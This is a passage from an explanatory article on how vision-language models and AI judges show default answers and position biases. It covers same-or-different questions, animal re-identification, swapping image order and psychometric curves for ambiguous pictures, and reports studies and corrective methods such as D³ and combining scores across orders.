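Wu and Latecki also built a test of 554 questions in which half the pairs were the same. InternVL3.5 scored highest of the eight models tested, with 65.7%, and Qwen3.5 came sixth with 60.8%. On the full GQA set, InternVL3.5 had come seventh. The balanced test used other annotations and included properties such as pattern and pose, so the answer key may not be the only reason for the change in ranking. Still, the two scores are close to what the recalculation predicts.

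### A preferred conclusion or a preferred word

Wu and Latecki then asked about every pair twice, using the word "same" in one question and "different" in the other. The two answers should be opposites, but on average the models gave the same answer both times for 31.4% of the pairs.

This test detects a preference for a word but can miss a preference for a conclusion. A model that always says "yes" contradicts itself on every pair, while a model that always concludes "different" never does, because it answers "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. Qwen3.5, which had the strongest lean toward "different", contradicted itself on only 5.7% of the pairs, the fewest of the eight models. LLaVA-1.5 did so on 91.6%, and the average falls to 22.8% without it. These two models' results suggest at least two separate preferences, although Wu and Latecki treat the uneven accuracies and the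 contradictions as signs of a single fixed preference.

The order of the options had a smaller effect. When the researchers listed "no" before "yes", six of the models changed 11.8% of their answers on average.

### Where the preference enters

A wrong answer could mean that the model misjudged the colors, or judged them correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. To find out which, Wu and Latecki asked about one object at a time, as in "What is the color of the frisbee?", without showing the model the original question. A fixed rule then labeled the pair "same" if the two replies used identical words and "different" otherwise. In one example, InternVL3 denied that a frisbee and a dress had different colors, but when asked about each object separately, it described the frisbee as white and the dress as red.

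The eight models gave 1,679 wrong direct answers, and their separate descriptions led to the right answer in 1,113 of those cases (66.3%). The descriptions also turned 283 right answers into wrong ones. A coin toss would correct about half of the wrong answers, but it would also make about half of the right ones wrong. On average, two models gave the same direct answer to 66.6% of the questions, while their descriptions led to the same answer on 90.8%.

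The rule can be right by accident on "different" pairs, because two wrong words usually differ. Wu and Latecki checked about 1,000 of the corrected answers against GQA's annotations. Both descriptions matched the annotations for 98.2% of "same" pairs but only 61.3% of "different" pairs. Some of the mismatches were probably reasonable alternatives, since at least six of the eight models gave the same word in 39% of them.

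Giving the models a better view of the objects barely helped, which suggests that their errors didn't come simply from failing to see the objects well enough. For 600 of the questions, the researchers cut out the two objects, enlarged them and showed them side by side. Average accuracy rose only from 68.2% to 69.3%. Drawing boxes around the objects in the original picture lowered accuracy by 5.3 points. Comparing the separate descriptions of the original picture raised accuracy to 83.8%.

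The researchers next gave seven of the models their own descriptions and asked the original question again. They left out LLaVA-1.5, which couldn't reliably compare two words even without a picture. The table covers the questions for which a model had described both objects.

| What the model received with the question | Accuracy | Followed its descriptions when they contradicted its direct answer |
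|---|---|---|
| The picture | 73.2% | |
| The picture and its descriptions | 79.9% | 78.7% |
| A plain gray picture and its descriptions | 86.3% | 96.8% |
| Its descriptions only | 88.1% | 99.8% |

Removing the picture helped most, and the gray picture helped almost as much, so the content of the real picture must have drawn the models away from their descriptions. Wu and Latecki conclude that the preference arises when a model chooses an answer with the image present.

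That conclusion is plausible but somewhat oversimplified. Without the picture, the model only has to compare two written words, which is easier than comparing two objects. One of the researchers' checks also suggests that part of the problem arises earlier. When a model described both objects in a single reply, it gave them different words more often, and accuracy on same pairs fell from 71.0% to 61.8%.

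There is separate evidence that a model can encode the right visual answer and lose it in later layers. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) describes a picture in which a slanted line inside a circle points to the topmost of 11 dots. People tend to choose a dot near the middle, and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 Instant and Gemini 3.5 Flash, erred in the same direction. The study also examined the internal states of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model. Simple classifiers applied to its image encoder identified the line's angle and the correct dot six to eight times more accurately than the model's own answers did. The correct answer was dominant in the middle layers, and the late layers replaced it only when the prompt asked for a visual judgment. This error is an illusion shared with people rather than a default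 answer, but the correct answer is lost at a similar stage.

### Describing first and deciding without the picture

Wu and Latecki turned these findings into a method called D³ (for "Describe, Don't Decide"), which requires no training. It has four steps:

1. Fixed sentence patterns pick out the two objects and the property from the question.
2. The model sees the picture and describes each object in a separate conversation, without the original question. It may reply "cannot tell".
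3. The fixed rule compares the descriptions. Alternatively, the model itself answers the original question from the two descriptions, without the picture.
4. The method averages this decision with the direct answer and chooses the option with the higher probability:

p = ½ p(direct) + ½ p(descriptions)

If either description is missing, the direct answer stands.

When the rule makes the decision, p(descriptions) is always 0 or 1, so the direct answer can't overturn the rule's decision. If the model gives "same" a probability of 99% but its descriptions differ, the average is 49.5% for "same" and 50.5% for "different". The direct answer can change the result only when the model makes the decision in step 3 and is less confident in that decision than in its direct answer. The rule and the model did almost equally well on GQA, with 84.1% and 83.9% for the seven models that could use both.

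On all 957 questions, D³ raised the eight models' average accuracy from 72.4% to 83.2%, slightly higher than the 82.8% that Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model about four times larger, scored with direct answers. The patterns could parse only the 670 color and material questions, so answers to the other 287 didn't change. Without seeing GQA's labels, one of the researchers labeled 120 of the questions whose answers changed, and the estimated gain was about the same with either set of labels.

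The uneven key accounts for little of this gain. On the 670 questions, accuracy on same pairs rose by 13 points to 71.0%, and accuracy on different pairs rose by about 16 points to 88.6%. Balanced accuracy rose from 65.1% to 79.8%. On the balanced test of 554 questions, the average rose from 61.0% to 75.1%. Contradictions between the "same" and "different" wordings fell from 31.4% to 3.4%.

All eight models still lean mildly toward "different": they were right on 80% to 91% of different pairs and 65% to 74% of same pairs. The rule may partly cause this, because it has no list of synonyms. If a model calls one brown table "brown" and another "tan", the rule outputs "different".

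### A correction that made the lean worse

For comparison, Wu and Latecki tried to correct the direct answers by moving each model's cut-off. For each property and wording, they used the test's own answers to choose the cut-off that gave the highest accuracy. This raised the average score on the 957 questions to 83.0%, almost the same as D³'s.

But the new cut-offs made the models answer "different" almost every time. Accuracy on different pairs rose to 97.6%, while accuracy on same pairs fell from 58.0% to 31.1%. Balanced accuracy was 64.3%, slightly lower than before the correction. Answering "different" to all 670 questions and keeping the direct answers to the rest would already have scored 76.8%. When the evidence is weak and one answer is correct more often than the other, strongly favoring that answer is the best way to raise plain accuracy, so tuning a cut-off on such an answer key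 is likely to produce that preference.

Other common remedies did little. Averaging answers over both option orders gained 0.4 points, and a majority vote over three wordings gained 0.6. These methods can reduce a preference for a position or a word, but they can't correct a model whose answer means "different" under every wording. Asking the models to reason step by step gained 2.8 points. Qwen3.5's built-in reasoning mode scored 3.1 points below its direct answers.

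### What D³ can't correct

D³ works only when a question compares identifiable things and one description of each is enough to answer it. It also can't repair a wrong description. Of the 849 errors that remained on the 670 questions, 646 came from descriptions that led to the wrong answer and 203 came from missing descriptions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "cannot tell" for 46% of the objects and gained 2.3 points. When InternVL2.5 described the objects for it, it gained 6.8 points.

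The method took 2.8 times as long as a direct answer, while step-by-step reasoning took 21.7 times as long. It improved results in all 79 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers tested, across eight models and ten benchmarks. However, some of those gains used outside help. All eight models relied on object locations from Qwen2.5-VL for questions about position, and on specialized measuring software for questions about depth and distance.

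Wu and Latecki tested no large commercial models. The largest model they tried D³ on was Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which gained 6 to 8 points on three of the other benchmarks. Size alone had therefore not solved the problem in that family, but the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### The same animal or a similar one?

The answer key in Wu and Latecki's main test favored models that tended to answer "different". In the Bio-VQA benchmark, Rayeed and colleagues used a balanced key for a related question, whether two photographs show the same individual whale shark, beluga whale, spotted hyena, leopard or Grevy's zebra. Most of these animals can be recognized by their spots or stripes, but belugas are recognizable mainly by their scars. For each species, the researchers made 1,000 pairs at each of three levels of difficulty, and half of the pairs showed the same animal.

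The hardest pairs, in which resemblance pointed to the wrong answer, revealed a wrong rule. A second set, sampled without regard to appearance, is better for measuring a default answer. The table gives results for four of the 18 models on that set, where "yes" means "same animal". The shares of "yes" answers and the last two columns are calculated from the published d′ and c. The neutral cut-off column assumes equal variance.

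| Model | "Yes" on same pairs | "Yes" on different pairs | d′ | c | Accuracy | Accuracy with neutral cut-off | Accuracy if one pair in ten were the same animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 66% | 39% | 0.70 | −0.08 | 64% | 64% | 61% |
| InternVL3-8B | 87% | 66% | 0.68 | −0.77 | 60% | 63% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 94% | 83% | 0.66 | −1.26 | 56% | 63% | 25% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 100% | 100% | 0 | −3.54 | 50% | 50% | 10% |

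The first three models have almost the same d′, but the more they lean toward "yes", the lower their accuracy. The same happened to GPT-5 in the balanced video test. Qwen2.5-VL-3B ranks third of the 18 models by d′ but tenth by accuracy.

An uneven answer key would matter even more here. In a wildlife survey, most pairs of photographs may show different animals. If only one pair in ten showed the same animal, Qwen2.5-VL-3B would score 25% and Qwen3-VL-32B 61%, even though they distinguish same-animal pairs from different-animal pairs about equally well.

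The task is hard even for specialized software. MegaDescriptor, a system built to recognize individual animals, had a d′ of 0.73 on the zebra pairs in this set, compared with an average of 0.39 for the 18 models.

Seventeen of the 18 models leaned toward "yes", whereas most of Wu and Latecki's models leaned toward "different". Four models were in both tests, and all four leaned toward "same" on the animals. Only three of Wu and Latecki's eight models leaned toward "same" on colors and materials, so at least one of the four must have switched to "different". A default can therefore depend on the question as well as on the model.

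People don't necessarily favor either answer on such questions. In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026), people judged whether two dots lay on the same object. They were right 90% of the time, with an average d′ of 2.78 and an average c of −0.03. This is only a rough comparison with the models, because the dot task was much easier for people than the animal task was for the models.

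Rayeed and colleagues also report that the models leaned further toward "yes" as the pairs became harder, which they consider the opposite of the caution expected from a model that tracked its own uncertainty. InternVL3-8B's c, for example, fell from −0.65 on the easy pairs to −1.02 on the hardest. But, as with POPE's plausible absent objects, c can fall without the cut-off moving.

The researchers used only one wording, in which "yes" always meant "the same animal", so, as they acknowledge, they can't tell how much of the lean came from the wording. Asking "Are these two different animals?" about the same pairs would separate a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for the conclusion "same".

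## Choosing the better of two images: repeating the question and swapping the order

When a question is about two images, their order alone can decide the answer. Developers often use models as judges, for example to pick the better of two generated images. When the two are close in quality, some of these judges usually choose whichever comes first, so "first" is their default answer. Swapping the images will expose this default, because the same answer then selects the other image. Repeating the question in the same order won't, because the judge will probably choose the first image again.

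In an early study of image quality, *2AFC Prompting of Large Multimodal Models for Image Quality Assessment*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2024) asked five models which of two images looked better, then asked again with the order reversed. They called a model consistent on a pair if it chose the same image both times, and left inconsistent pairs out of their rankings. On six public image collections, OpenAI's GPT-4V was consistent on 82% of pairs and the four open models on 19% to 43%. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the open models must often have chosen by position. Two of them chose the second image more than 70% of the time, and another chose the first about 80% of the time.

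Position mattered more when the images were hard to tell apart. When two versions of a picture differed only in the amount of random noise, GPT-4V's consistency fell to 22%, compared with 89% for a human tester.

### Why position can matter

Most language models process each part of the input without access to later parts, so the first image can affect how the model processes the second, but not the reverse. The images also have different labels, such as "1" and "2", and a model may favor one label. A small advantage from position or label won't matter if one image is clearly better, but it can decide a close comparison.

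Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026, *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*) showed judges three images and reversed only the numbers, to separate the effect of an image's number from that of its position. With ordinary numbering, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the last image, number 3, in 45% of 100 sets. With the numbers reversed, it chose the last image, now number 1, in 19% of sets and the first, now number 3, in 66%. The model therefore favored the number 3. It may also have had a weaker preference for the first position, which ordinary numbering would have partly hidden.

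Labels don't always cause the bias. *When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) found that Qwen3-VL-4B favored the first of three or four images, and that the letters used as labels did not cause this. Qwen3-VL-8B favored the first of two images but the last of three or eight, so a bias measured in one format is a poor basis for correcting answers in another.

### Why repeats miss a preference for the first image

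Let p be the probability that a judge answers "first" in the original order, and q the probability that it does so after the swap. Two runs in the original order disagree with probability

2p(1 − p)

One run in each order selects different images with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

because giving the same answer in both orders means choosing different images.

| Invented judge | Says "first", original order | Says "first", swapped order | Choice changes on a repeat | Choice changes on a swap |
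|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first place | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Leans to the first place | 90% | 90% | 18% | 82% |
| Has no preference | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Leans to one of the images | 90% | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| Always picks the same image | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Repeating the question can't distinguish a judge that favors a position from one that favors an image, since both change their choice 18% of the time. Swapping the order of the images easily distinguishes them. Repeats are still needed as a control, because a judge with no preference will also reverse half its choices after a swap.

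In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges comparing written answers and found that some were both stable and biased. They measured position bias as how far the share of choices going to the first answer was from 50%. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had biases of 19 and 12.5 percentage points, even though their test-retest reliability was above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They ran every model at temperature 0, which makes repeats agree more often, so high reliability is even weaker evidence of sound judgment.

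Newer models were not always less biased. Claude Opus 4.6 had a bias of only 0.4 points, but GPT-5.4 had a bias of 8.3, compared with 4.5 for GPT-4o. These averages can also hide order effects. A judge that favors the first answer on half of the pairs and the second on the other half has an average bias of zero, even though swapping the order always changes which answer it picks.

### EditJudgeBias: swaps and repeats on edited pictures

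*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) compared swapping the order of two images with repeating the question. Its benchmark, EditJudgeBias, appeared in October 2026 and includes 616 pairs of edited images. Each pair shows two attempts to follow the same instruction, such as removing a car, on the same original. The judge answers A, B or "tie".

The researchers define stability as the share of pairs on which the judge's preference survives a swap:

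S = (1/N) Σ 1[J(x₂, x₁) = m(J(x₁, x₂))]

Here J is the judge's answer, N is the number of pairs, and m swaps A and B but leaves a tie unchanged. The bracket is 1 if the two answers match after this swap and 0 if they don't. A judge that always answers A has a stability of 0.

| Judge | Stability | Preference changed after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.5-flash | 89.9% | 10.1% |
| gpt-5.5 | 84.6% | 15.4% |
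| kimi-k2.5 | 79.6% | 20.4% |
| VIEScore (GPT-4o with a special scoring guide) | 68.8% | 31.2% |
| qwen3.5-plus | 35.2% | 64.8% |

Swapping the pictures reversed 60.9% of qwen3.5-plus's decisions, while repeating the identical question reversed 10.5%. (The table's 64.8% is slightly higher, probably because it also counts pairs judged a tie in only one order.) Across the five judges, repeats reversed between 1.0% and 10.5% of decisions. Huang and colleagues tested a sixth judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, separately. Swaps reversed 45.5% of its decisions and repeats only 1.2%, so it would have seemed almost perfectly dependable if tested with repeats alone.

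### The MJ-Bench test: random order or both orders

In November 2026, Chang and colleagues reported a similar test on 729 pairs from MJ-Bench, a public benchmark for judges of generated images. Each pair comes with a caption and a record of which image human annotators preferred. Qwen3-VL-8B picked the preferred image 86.6% of the time when it came first and 45.1% when it came second. The label pull, which is the difference between these accuracies, is 0.415, and the balanced accuracy, which is their average, is about 65.8%.

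Showing each pair once in a random order gives the same 65.8% on average, because the preferred image comes first half the time. Asking in both orders and combining the scores raised accuracy to 70.1%. The last column of the table gives signal detection theory's prediction for a neutral cut-off, calculated from the first two columns.

| Judge | Right when preferred image is first | Right when it is second | Random order | Both orders combined | Predicted with neutral cut-off |
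|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.6% | 45.1% | 65.8% | 70.1% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 78.6% | 57.2% | 67.9% | 70.2% | 68.7% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 86.4% | 43.3% | 64.8% | 70.5% | 67.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 83.2% | 49.7% | 66.4% | 69.4% | 68.3% |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 68.4% | 61.0% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.8% |

Chang and colleagues combined the orders by adding log-odds, the logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's. Suppose the judge's evidence for the preferred image is worth e, and coming first is worth a fixed bonus b. The log-odds for the preferred image are then

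e + b when it comes first

e − b when it comes second

and their sum is 2e. The bonus cancels, leaving only the evidence. A random order doesn't remove the bonus from any answer. It only ensures that the bonus helps the preferred image about as often as it hurts it. Randomizing therefore makes the average fair, while combining can also correct individual answers.

If coming first never counts against an image, the results for Qwen3-VL-8B divide the pairs into three groups. The judge is right in both orders on 45.1% of pairs, wrong in both on 13.4%, and picks whichever image comes first on the other 41.5%. Using a random order gets half of these order-dependent pairs right. Combining the scores gets about 60% of them right, which accounts for the whole gain of 4.3 points.

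For example, suppose the judge gives image X a 90% probability when X comes first, and gives image Y 70% when Y comes first. The judge picks the first image both times, but gives X the higher probability. X's average probability over the two orders is (90% + 30%)/2 = 60%, so X wins. With two options, averaging probabilities and adding log-odds always select the same winner.

The gain was larger for judges with a stronger position bias, and UnifiedReward-7B, which had the weakest, gained nothing. For the other four judges, the combined scores were slightly above the neutral cut-off prediction, perhaps because two readings of the same pair cancel some random error. These differences are within the margin of error.

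### Three rules for two answers

Many commercial models return only text, so their users can't always add scores. Users can instead keep only the pairs for which the model picks the same image in both orders, or count a disagreement as a tie. The table shows the results of applying the rules to Qwen3-VL-8B on MJ-Bench, using the same three groups.

| Rule | Pairs included in the score | Pairs with a winner | Score |
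|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | 100% | 100% | 65.8% |
| Average the scores from both orders | 100% | 100% | 70.1% |
| Keep only agreeing verdicts | 58.5% | 58.5% | 77.1% |
| Count disagreement as a tie worth half a point | 100% | 58.5% | 65.8% |

Keeping only pairs where the two verdicts agree produces the highest score, but it drops two pairs in five, mostly the hard ones. The tie rule gives exactly the score that a random order would give on average, since a judge that changes its verdict when the order is swapped is right in one of the two orders. The rule removes the random variation from the choice of order but can't recover the weak evidence in the judge's probabilities.

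Huang and colleagues reported how many pairs of edited pictures were left without a winner when both orders had to agree. Each cell below gives the share of pairs with a winner, followed by accuracy on those pairs. The lenient rule also accepts a winner if the other order produced a tie.

| Judge | One order | Both orders, lenient rule | Both orders must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.5-flash | 83.6% / 88.5% | 85.2% / 89.3% | 76.7% / 91.4% |
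| gpt-5.5 | 92.7% / 84.5% | 87.0% / 88.4% | 80.8% / 89.0% |
| kimi-k2.5 | 97.7% / 87.8% | 81.3% / 91.6% | 79.4% / 92.8% |
| VIEScore | 94.3% / 72.6% | 68.0% / 81.9% | 63.5% / 82.7% |
| qwen3.5-plus | 98.1% / 49.9% | 34.0% / 34.4% | 31.1% / 36.7% |

Requiring agreement halved kimi-k2.5's wrong verdicts, from about 12% of all pairs to 6%, but its correct verdicts also fell from 86% to 74%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong verdict is than no verdict.

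qwen3.5-plus was less accurate when both orders produced the same winner. On those pairs, it chose the edit that people preferred only 36.7% of the time, which is too low to be chance with a hundred or more pairs. It may have followed a wrong rule about what makes a good edit. Repeating the question or swapping the order can't detect such a rule, because the judge picks the same picture every time. Detecting it requires comparing the judge's choices with human preferences or another answer key.

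Seo found that the value of requiring agreement also depends on the judge. Qwen3-VL-4B picked the first image in 49% of calls, compared with 28% expected by chance, and made the same choice in all three orders on only 40.3% of prompts. On those prompts, people rated its choices 0.141 higher than a random pick, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the rest, they rated its choices 0.030 lower than a random pick.

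Voting over the three orders gave an average advantage of 0.065 across all prompts. Keeping only the unanimous choices and picking at random for the other prompts would give about 0.057, so abstaining when the orders disagreed was no better than voting for this judge. For a larger judge with little position bias, requiring agreement mostly discarded good decisions.

Agreement between two different judges can be an even less reliable guide. Qwen3-VL-4B and a weaker model, SmolVLM2, both favored images shown early, and on the 59 prompts where they chose the same image, their choices were worse than random.

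The choice of rule can matter more when a judge's verdicts are used in a later step. Chang and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B compare all 28 pairs among eight generated images and select the image with the most wins. They used a separate model of human preferences to measure how much better that image was than a random one, as a share of the best possible improvement. The share was 47.7% when each pair was judged in one order, 56.1% when both orders were used and disagreements counted as ties, and 62.7% when the scores from both orders were added. The rule mattered partly because ties were common. When comparing images that people had ranked in the top three for a prompt, this judge picked whichever image was shown first, in both orders, on 45% of pairs.

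The researchers also used the judge's verdicts as rewards for training an image generator. When they asked about each pair once, always showing the earlier-generated image first, the average reward fell from 0.625 for the first image in a group to 0.376 for the last, so the generator was partly rewarded for the order in which it produced the images. After training with one order, its images beat the original generator's on 62.6% of prompts. The figure was 63.2% with ties and 66.4% with added scores, but the difference between these two is within the margin of error.

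### What repeats do reveal

Repeating the question shows how strongly a model favors one answer. Answering "first" in six runs out of ten suggests that both answers have substantial probability, while answering "first" in all ten suggests a strong preference, though possibly only for a position. Repeats can miss the less likely answer if the temperature or top_p is too low. Chang and colleagues read Qwen3-VL-8B's probabilities directly and found that repeating a message with eight images never changed the top choice, while reordering the images changed it in 62.5% of groups.

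Commercial models can vary more. In a small check by the same researchers, Claude Opus 5.5 changed about 8% of its choices among several images when it received the same message again. This variation is useful when a model returns only text, because repeated runs in each order let the tester estimate the two probabilities that the averaging rule needs. For example, if a model answers "first" in all ten runs with one order and in six of ten with the other, the average favors the image that came first in the order with ten "first" answers.

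Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, developed another use for repeats. They asked a question 30 times in separate conversations, then 30 times within one conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers. The B-score of an answer a is the difference in how often it appears:

B(a) = P(a, separate conversations) − P(a, one conversation)

When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o answered "7" about 70% of the time in separate conversations but only about 10% of the time when it could see its earlier answers. The B-score is the first rate minus the second, about 0.6 in this case, so a positive score means the model gives an answer less often once it can see its earlier ones.

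A score near zero is harder to interpret because the model may be identifying the correct answer, strongly favoring one option, or already spreading its answers evenly.

The researchers tested eight models, most of them from 2024, on written questions. On four-option questions that asked for a random choice, the most common answer's share fell from 77% to 29% when the models could see their earlier answers. On questions about preferences, it fell only from 89% to 68%. This suggests the method can help separate an arbitrary favorite from a firmer preference. But asking which image is better, unlike asking for a random choice, gives a model no good reason to vary its answers. It might repeat a default answer just to stay consistent, and the B-score would then be near zero.

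The B-score as Vo and colleagues used it also can't detect a preference for whichever image comes first, because they shuffled the options every time. A judge that always picks the first of two images would choose each image about half the time in both settings, so both images would have a B-score near zero.

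## Ambiguous images: finding the point at which the answer changes

A default answer has most influence when a picture is hard to read, just as models that compare two images rely most on position when the images are close in quality. A test with only clear pictures can therefore miss the default. A graded series of pictures, for example from clearly a duck to clearly a rabbit, is much more likely to reveal it. The tester records how often the model answers "rabbit" at each step and fits a curve, called a psychometric function, to the results. The point of subjective equality is the step at which the model gives the two answers equally often. A default of "rabbit" moves that point toward the duck end.

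### Midpoint, slope and lapse rate

Let x be the share of rabbit in the picture, from 0 to 1. A common choice of curve is the logistic function:

P("rabbit") = λ + (1 − 2λ) / (1 + exp[−β(x − m)])

The midpoint, m, is the point of subjective equality. The slope, β, measures how sharply the answers change around it. The lapse rate, λ, is the share of answers that are wrong even on the clearest pictures. Fitting the curve usually means finding the parameter values that make the observed answers most probable. The midpoint corresponds roughly to the criterion c and the slope to d′, but both are in units of the picture series.

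The table shows how often three invented models answer "rabbit". All have a lapse rate of 0.02. Models A and B both have a slope of 20, but A's midpoint is 0.5 and B's is 0.35. Model C has a midpoint of 0.5 and a slope of 8.

| Share of rabbit in the picture | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 4% | 28% | 18% |
| 0.4 | 13% | 72% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 93% | 50% |
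| 0.6 | 87% | 97% | 68% |
| 0.7 | 96% | 98% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| Accuracy, leaving out 0.5 | 94% | 82% | 81% |

B and C have almost the same accuracy for different reasons. B responds to changes in the picture as sharply as A does but favors "rabbit", while C favors neither answer but responds less sharply. If the test used only the clearest pictures (0.1 and 0.9), A and B would both score 98%, and B's default would not show in the scores.

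Separate accuracies for the two kinds of picture would also reveal B's lean, since it gets 66% of the ducks right and 98% of the rabbits. But those figures depend on which pictures the tester included, while the midpoint doesn't as long as the series covers the range in which the answers change.

The shape of the curve can also show how a default works. If the model has graded evidence and a low cut-off for "rabbit", the whole curve moves sideways. If the model fails to read 30% of pictures, however clear they are, and calls those rabbits, it will say "rabbit" to 30% of even the clearest ducks, so the curve will start at 30% instead of near zero. A graded series can distinguish these two cases if the fitted curve has a separate lapse rate for each end, but a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates can't.

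Sampling settings affect the slope more than the midpoint. Softmax divides the difference between the two answers' scores by the temperature T. For a single series of pictures, and ignoring lapses, this changes the slope to β/T and leaves the midpoint at m. Greedy decoding turns the curve into a step at m. Slopes are therefore not comparable between models run at different temperatures, and a tester who uses greedy decoding needs several pictures at each level to see a gradual change.

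### Ducks, rabbits and blends

Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, built a series of this kind. An image generator first turns a text prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then draws a picture to match. The researchers mixed the embeddings of "a duck" and "a rabbit":

mixed embedding = (1 − α) × duck embedding + α × rabbit embedding

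They used five values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 and six guidance settings, which control how closely the generator (Stable Diffusion v1.5) follows the text. Ten random starting points for each combination gave 300 pictures. Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and then chose "duck" or "rabbit".

The machines in the comparison were eight image classifiers, which give a probability to each of 1,000 fixed categories. Unlike the models in most of the earlier tests, they receive no question and produce no words. Hu and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the three rabbit categories and, separately, of the two duck categories, then rescaled the two averages to add up to 1. They used these probabilities to draw a random "duck" or "rabbit" answer for each picture, and repeated this to create 19 simulated participants per classifier. This let them fit the same curve to people and machines.

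The table gives results for people and five of the classifiers at a guidance setting of 7.5. The slope here is the rise in the probability of "rabbit" per unit of α at the midpoint, which equals (1 − 2λ)β/4. The last column is calculated from the other two and ignores lapses.

| | Midpoint | Slope at midpoint | "Rabbit" answers to an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.480 | 6.4 | 62% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.455 | 8.5 | 82% |
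| ConvNeXt-Base | 0.432 | 8.2 | 90% |
| AlexNet | 0.418 | 7.2 | 91% |
| MobileNetV3-L | 0.402 | 8.3 | 96% |
| CORnet-S | 0.399 | 7.2 | 95% |

At every guidance setting, people's midpoint was closer to 0.5 than any classifier's. Across the settings, the midpoint ranged from 0.469 to 0.494 for people and from 0.362 to 0.464 for the classifiers.

A midpoint below 0.5 does not prove a bias, because a picture made from an even mix of two embeddings may not look halfway between the animals. The gap between people and classifiers is better evidence, since both judged the same pictures. But that gap may partly reflect the list of categories, because the only two for ducks were "drake" and "red-breasted merganser", and neither covers ducks in general. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the difference comes from the classifiers' training or from the generated images.

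The slopes need more caution. Most classifiers had steeper curves than people, but the classifiers' answers were drawn at random from their probabilities. Always choosing the more probable animal would have produced different slopes. Another problem is that all nine published slopes at this setting lie above their own 95% confidence intervals. The slope for people, for example, is 6.37, but its interval is 4.38 to 5.90.

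In a second series, which blended elephants with rabbits, the classifiers again leaned further than people did, but by a smaller margin. AlexNet leaned toward "elephant", so a general preference for "rabbit" can't explain both of its results.

### One picture with two complete readings

Each blend is a hybrid of two animals, while the classic duck-rabbit drawing is a complete duck and a complete rabbit at once. Psychologists call such pictures bistable because a viewer sees one reading at a time and may switch between them.

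Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, collected 29 ambiguous images and tested twelve models of that period on them, including LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and BLIP-2. They measured the probability each model gave to each of the two readings as a label. Most models gave one reading a clearly higher probability. The average probability across models was 61% for "duck" and 64% for "two faces" (in the picture that can also be seen as a vase).

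Such averages can hide strong preferences in opposite directions. For the drawing that can be seen as either a young or an old woman, the average was 51%, although the researchers report that models were very rarely indifferent between two readings.

Changing the brightness or tint of the pictures had little effect on the answers, while changing the prompt or using synonyms for the labels had more. Two versions of BLIP-2 trained on the same pictures and captions, but with different language models, had almost opposite preferences for some pictures, so the language model contributed to the choice. Bistable pictures can't show how much a picture would have to change to overcome a preference, though, because each is a single image with no graded series around it.

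*Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, looked inside LLaVA-1.6-7B for the choice between readings. The researchers collected 3,320 responses to 83 bistable pictures. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of the part of the model that processes images, to break that output into separate features. For 69 pictures, they had a set of features for each reading, such as duck features and rabbit features. Both sets were active for 50 of the 69 (72%), including all 12 duck-rabbit pictures for which one reading dominated the model's captions.

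A model that outputs only "duck" may therefore also have detected a rabbit. The researchers conclude that the model selects one interpretation after the image-processing stage. To test this, they directly changed the activity of the features. This turned 33% of the captions for the one-sided duck-rabbit pictures into rabbit captions, but changed none of the captions for the young-or-old-woman pictures at any strength they tried.

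The result for the women supports their conclusion more clearly than the result for the ducks. If strengthening the rabbit features can change a caption, the caption also depends on the balance between the two sets of features, which can both be active without being equally strong.

### A faint pattern and a readiness to say "yes"

In a detection task, the series runs from nothing to something. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed eight open models squares of visual noise at 160 levels of contrast and asked questions such as "Is there a pattern on the image?" The models had roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters and included versions of Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-1.5. For each model, the researchers fitted the share of "yes" answers with a Weibull curve:

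P("yes") = 1 − exp[−(contrast/a)^b]

Here a sets the position of the curve and b sets its steepness. The threshold is the contrast at which the model answers "yes" half the time, and sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold.

Each model answered under 25 wordings, and its estimated sensitivity depended heavily on the wording. The published measures describe how closely a model's answers agreed across wordings, but they don't include a separate threshold for each wording. The InternVL2.5 models changed their answers most, and LLaVA-1.5-7B was among the steadier models. Some of this variation is reasonable, because a careful observer could answer "Is there a noise on the image?" and "Is there a motif on the image?" differently about the same square.

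A low threshold can mean good vision or merely a readiness to say "yes". Blank trials, which contain no pattern, are the usual way to tell. This series did include blanks, since its contrast levels started at zero, but Hernández-Cámara and colleagues don't report how often the models said "yes" to them. Their curve also equals zero at zero contrast by definition, so it can't represent a model that sees patterns in blank squares. A more general curve adds g, the share of "yes" answers to blanks:

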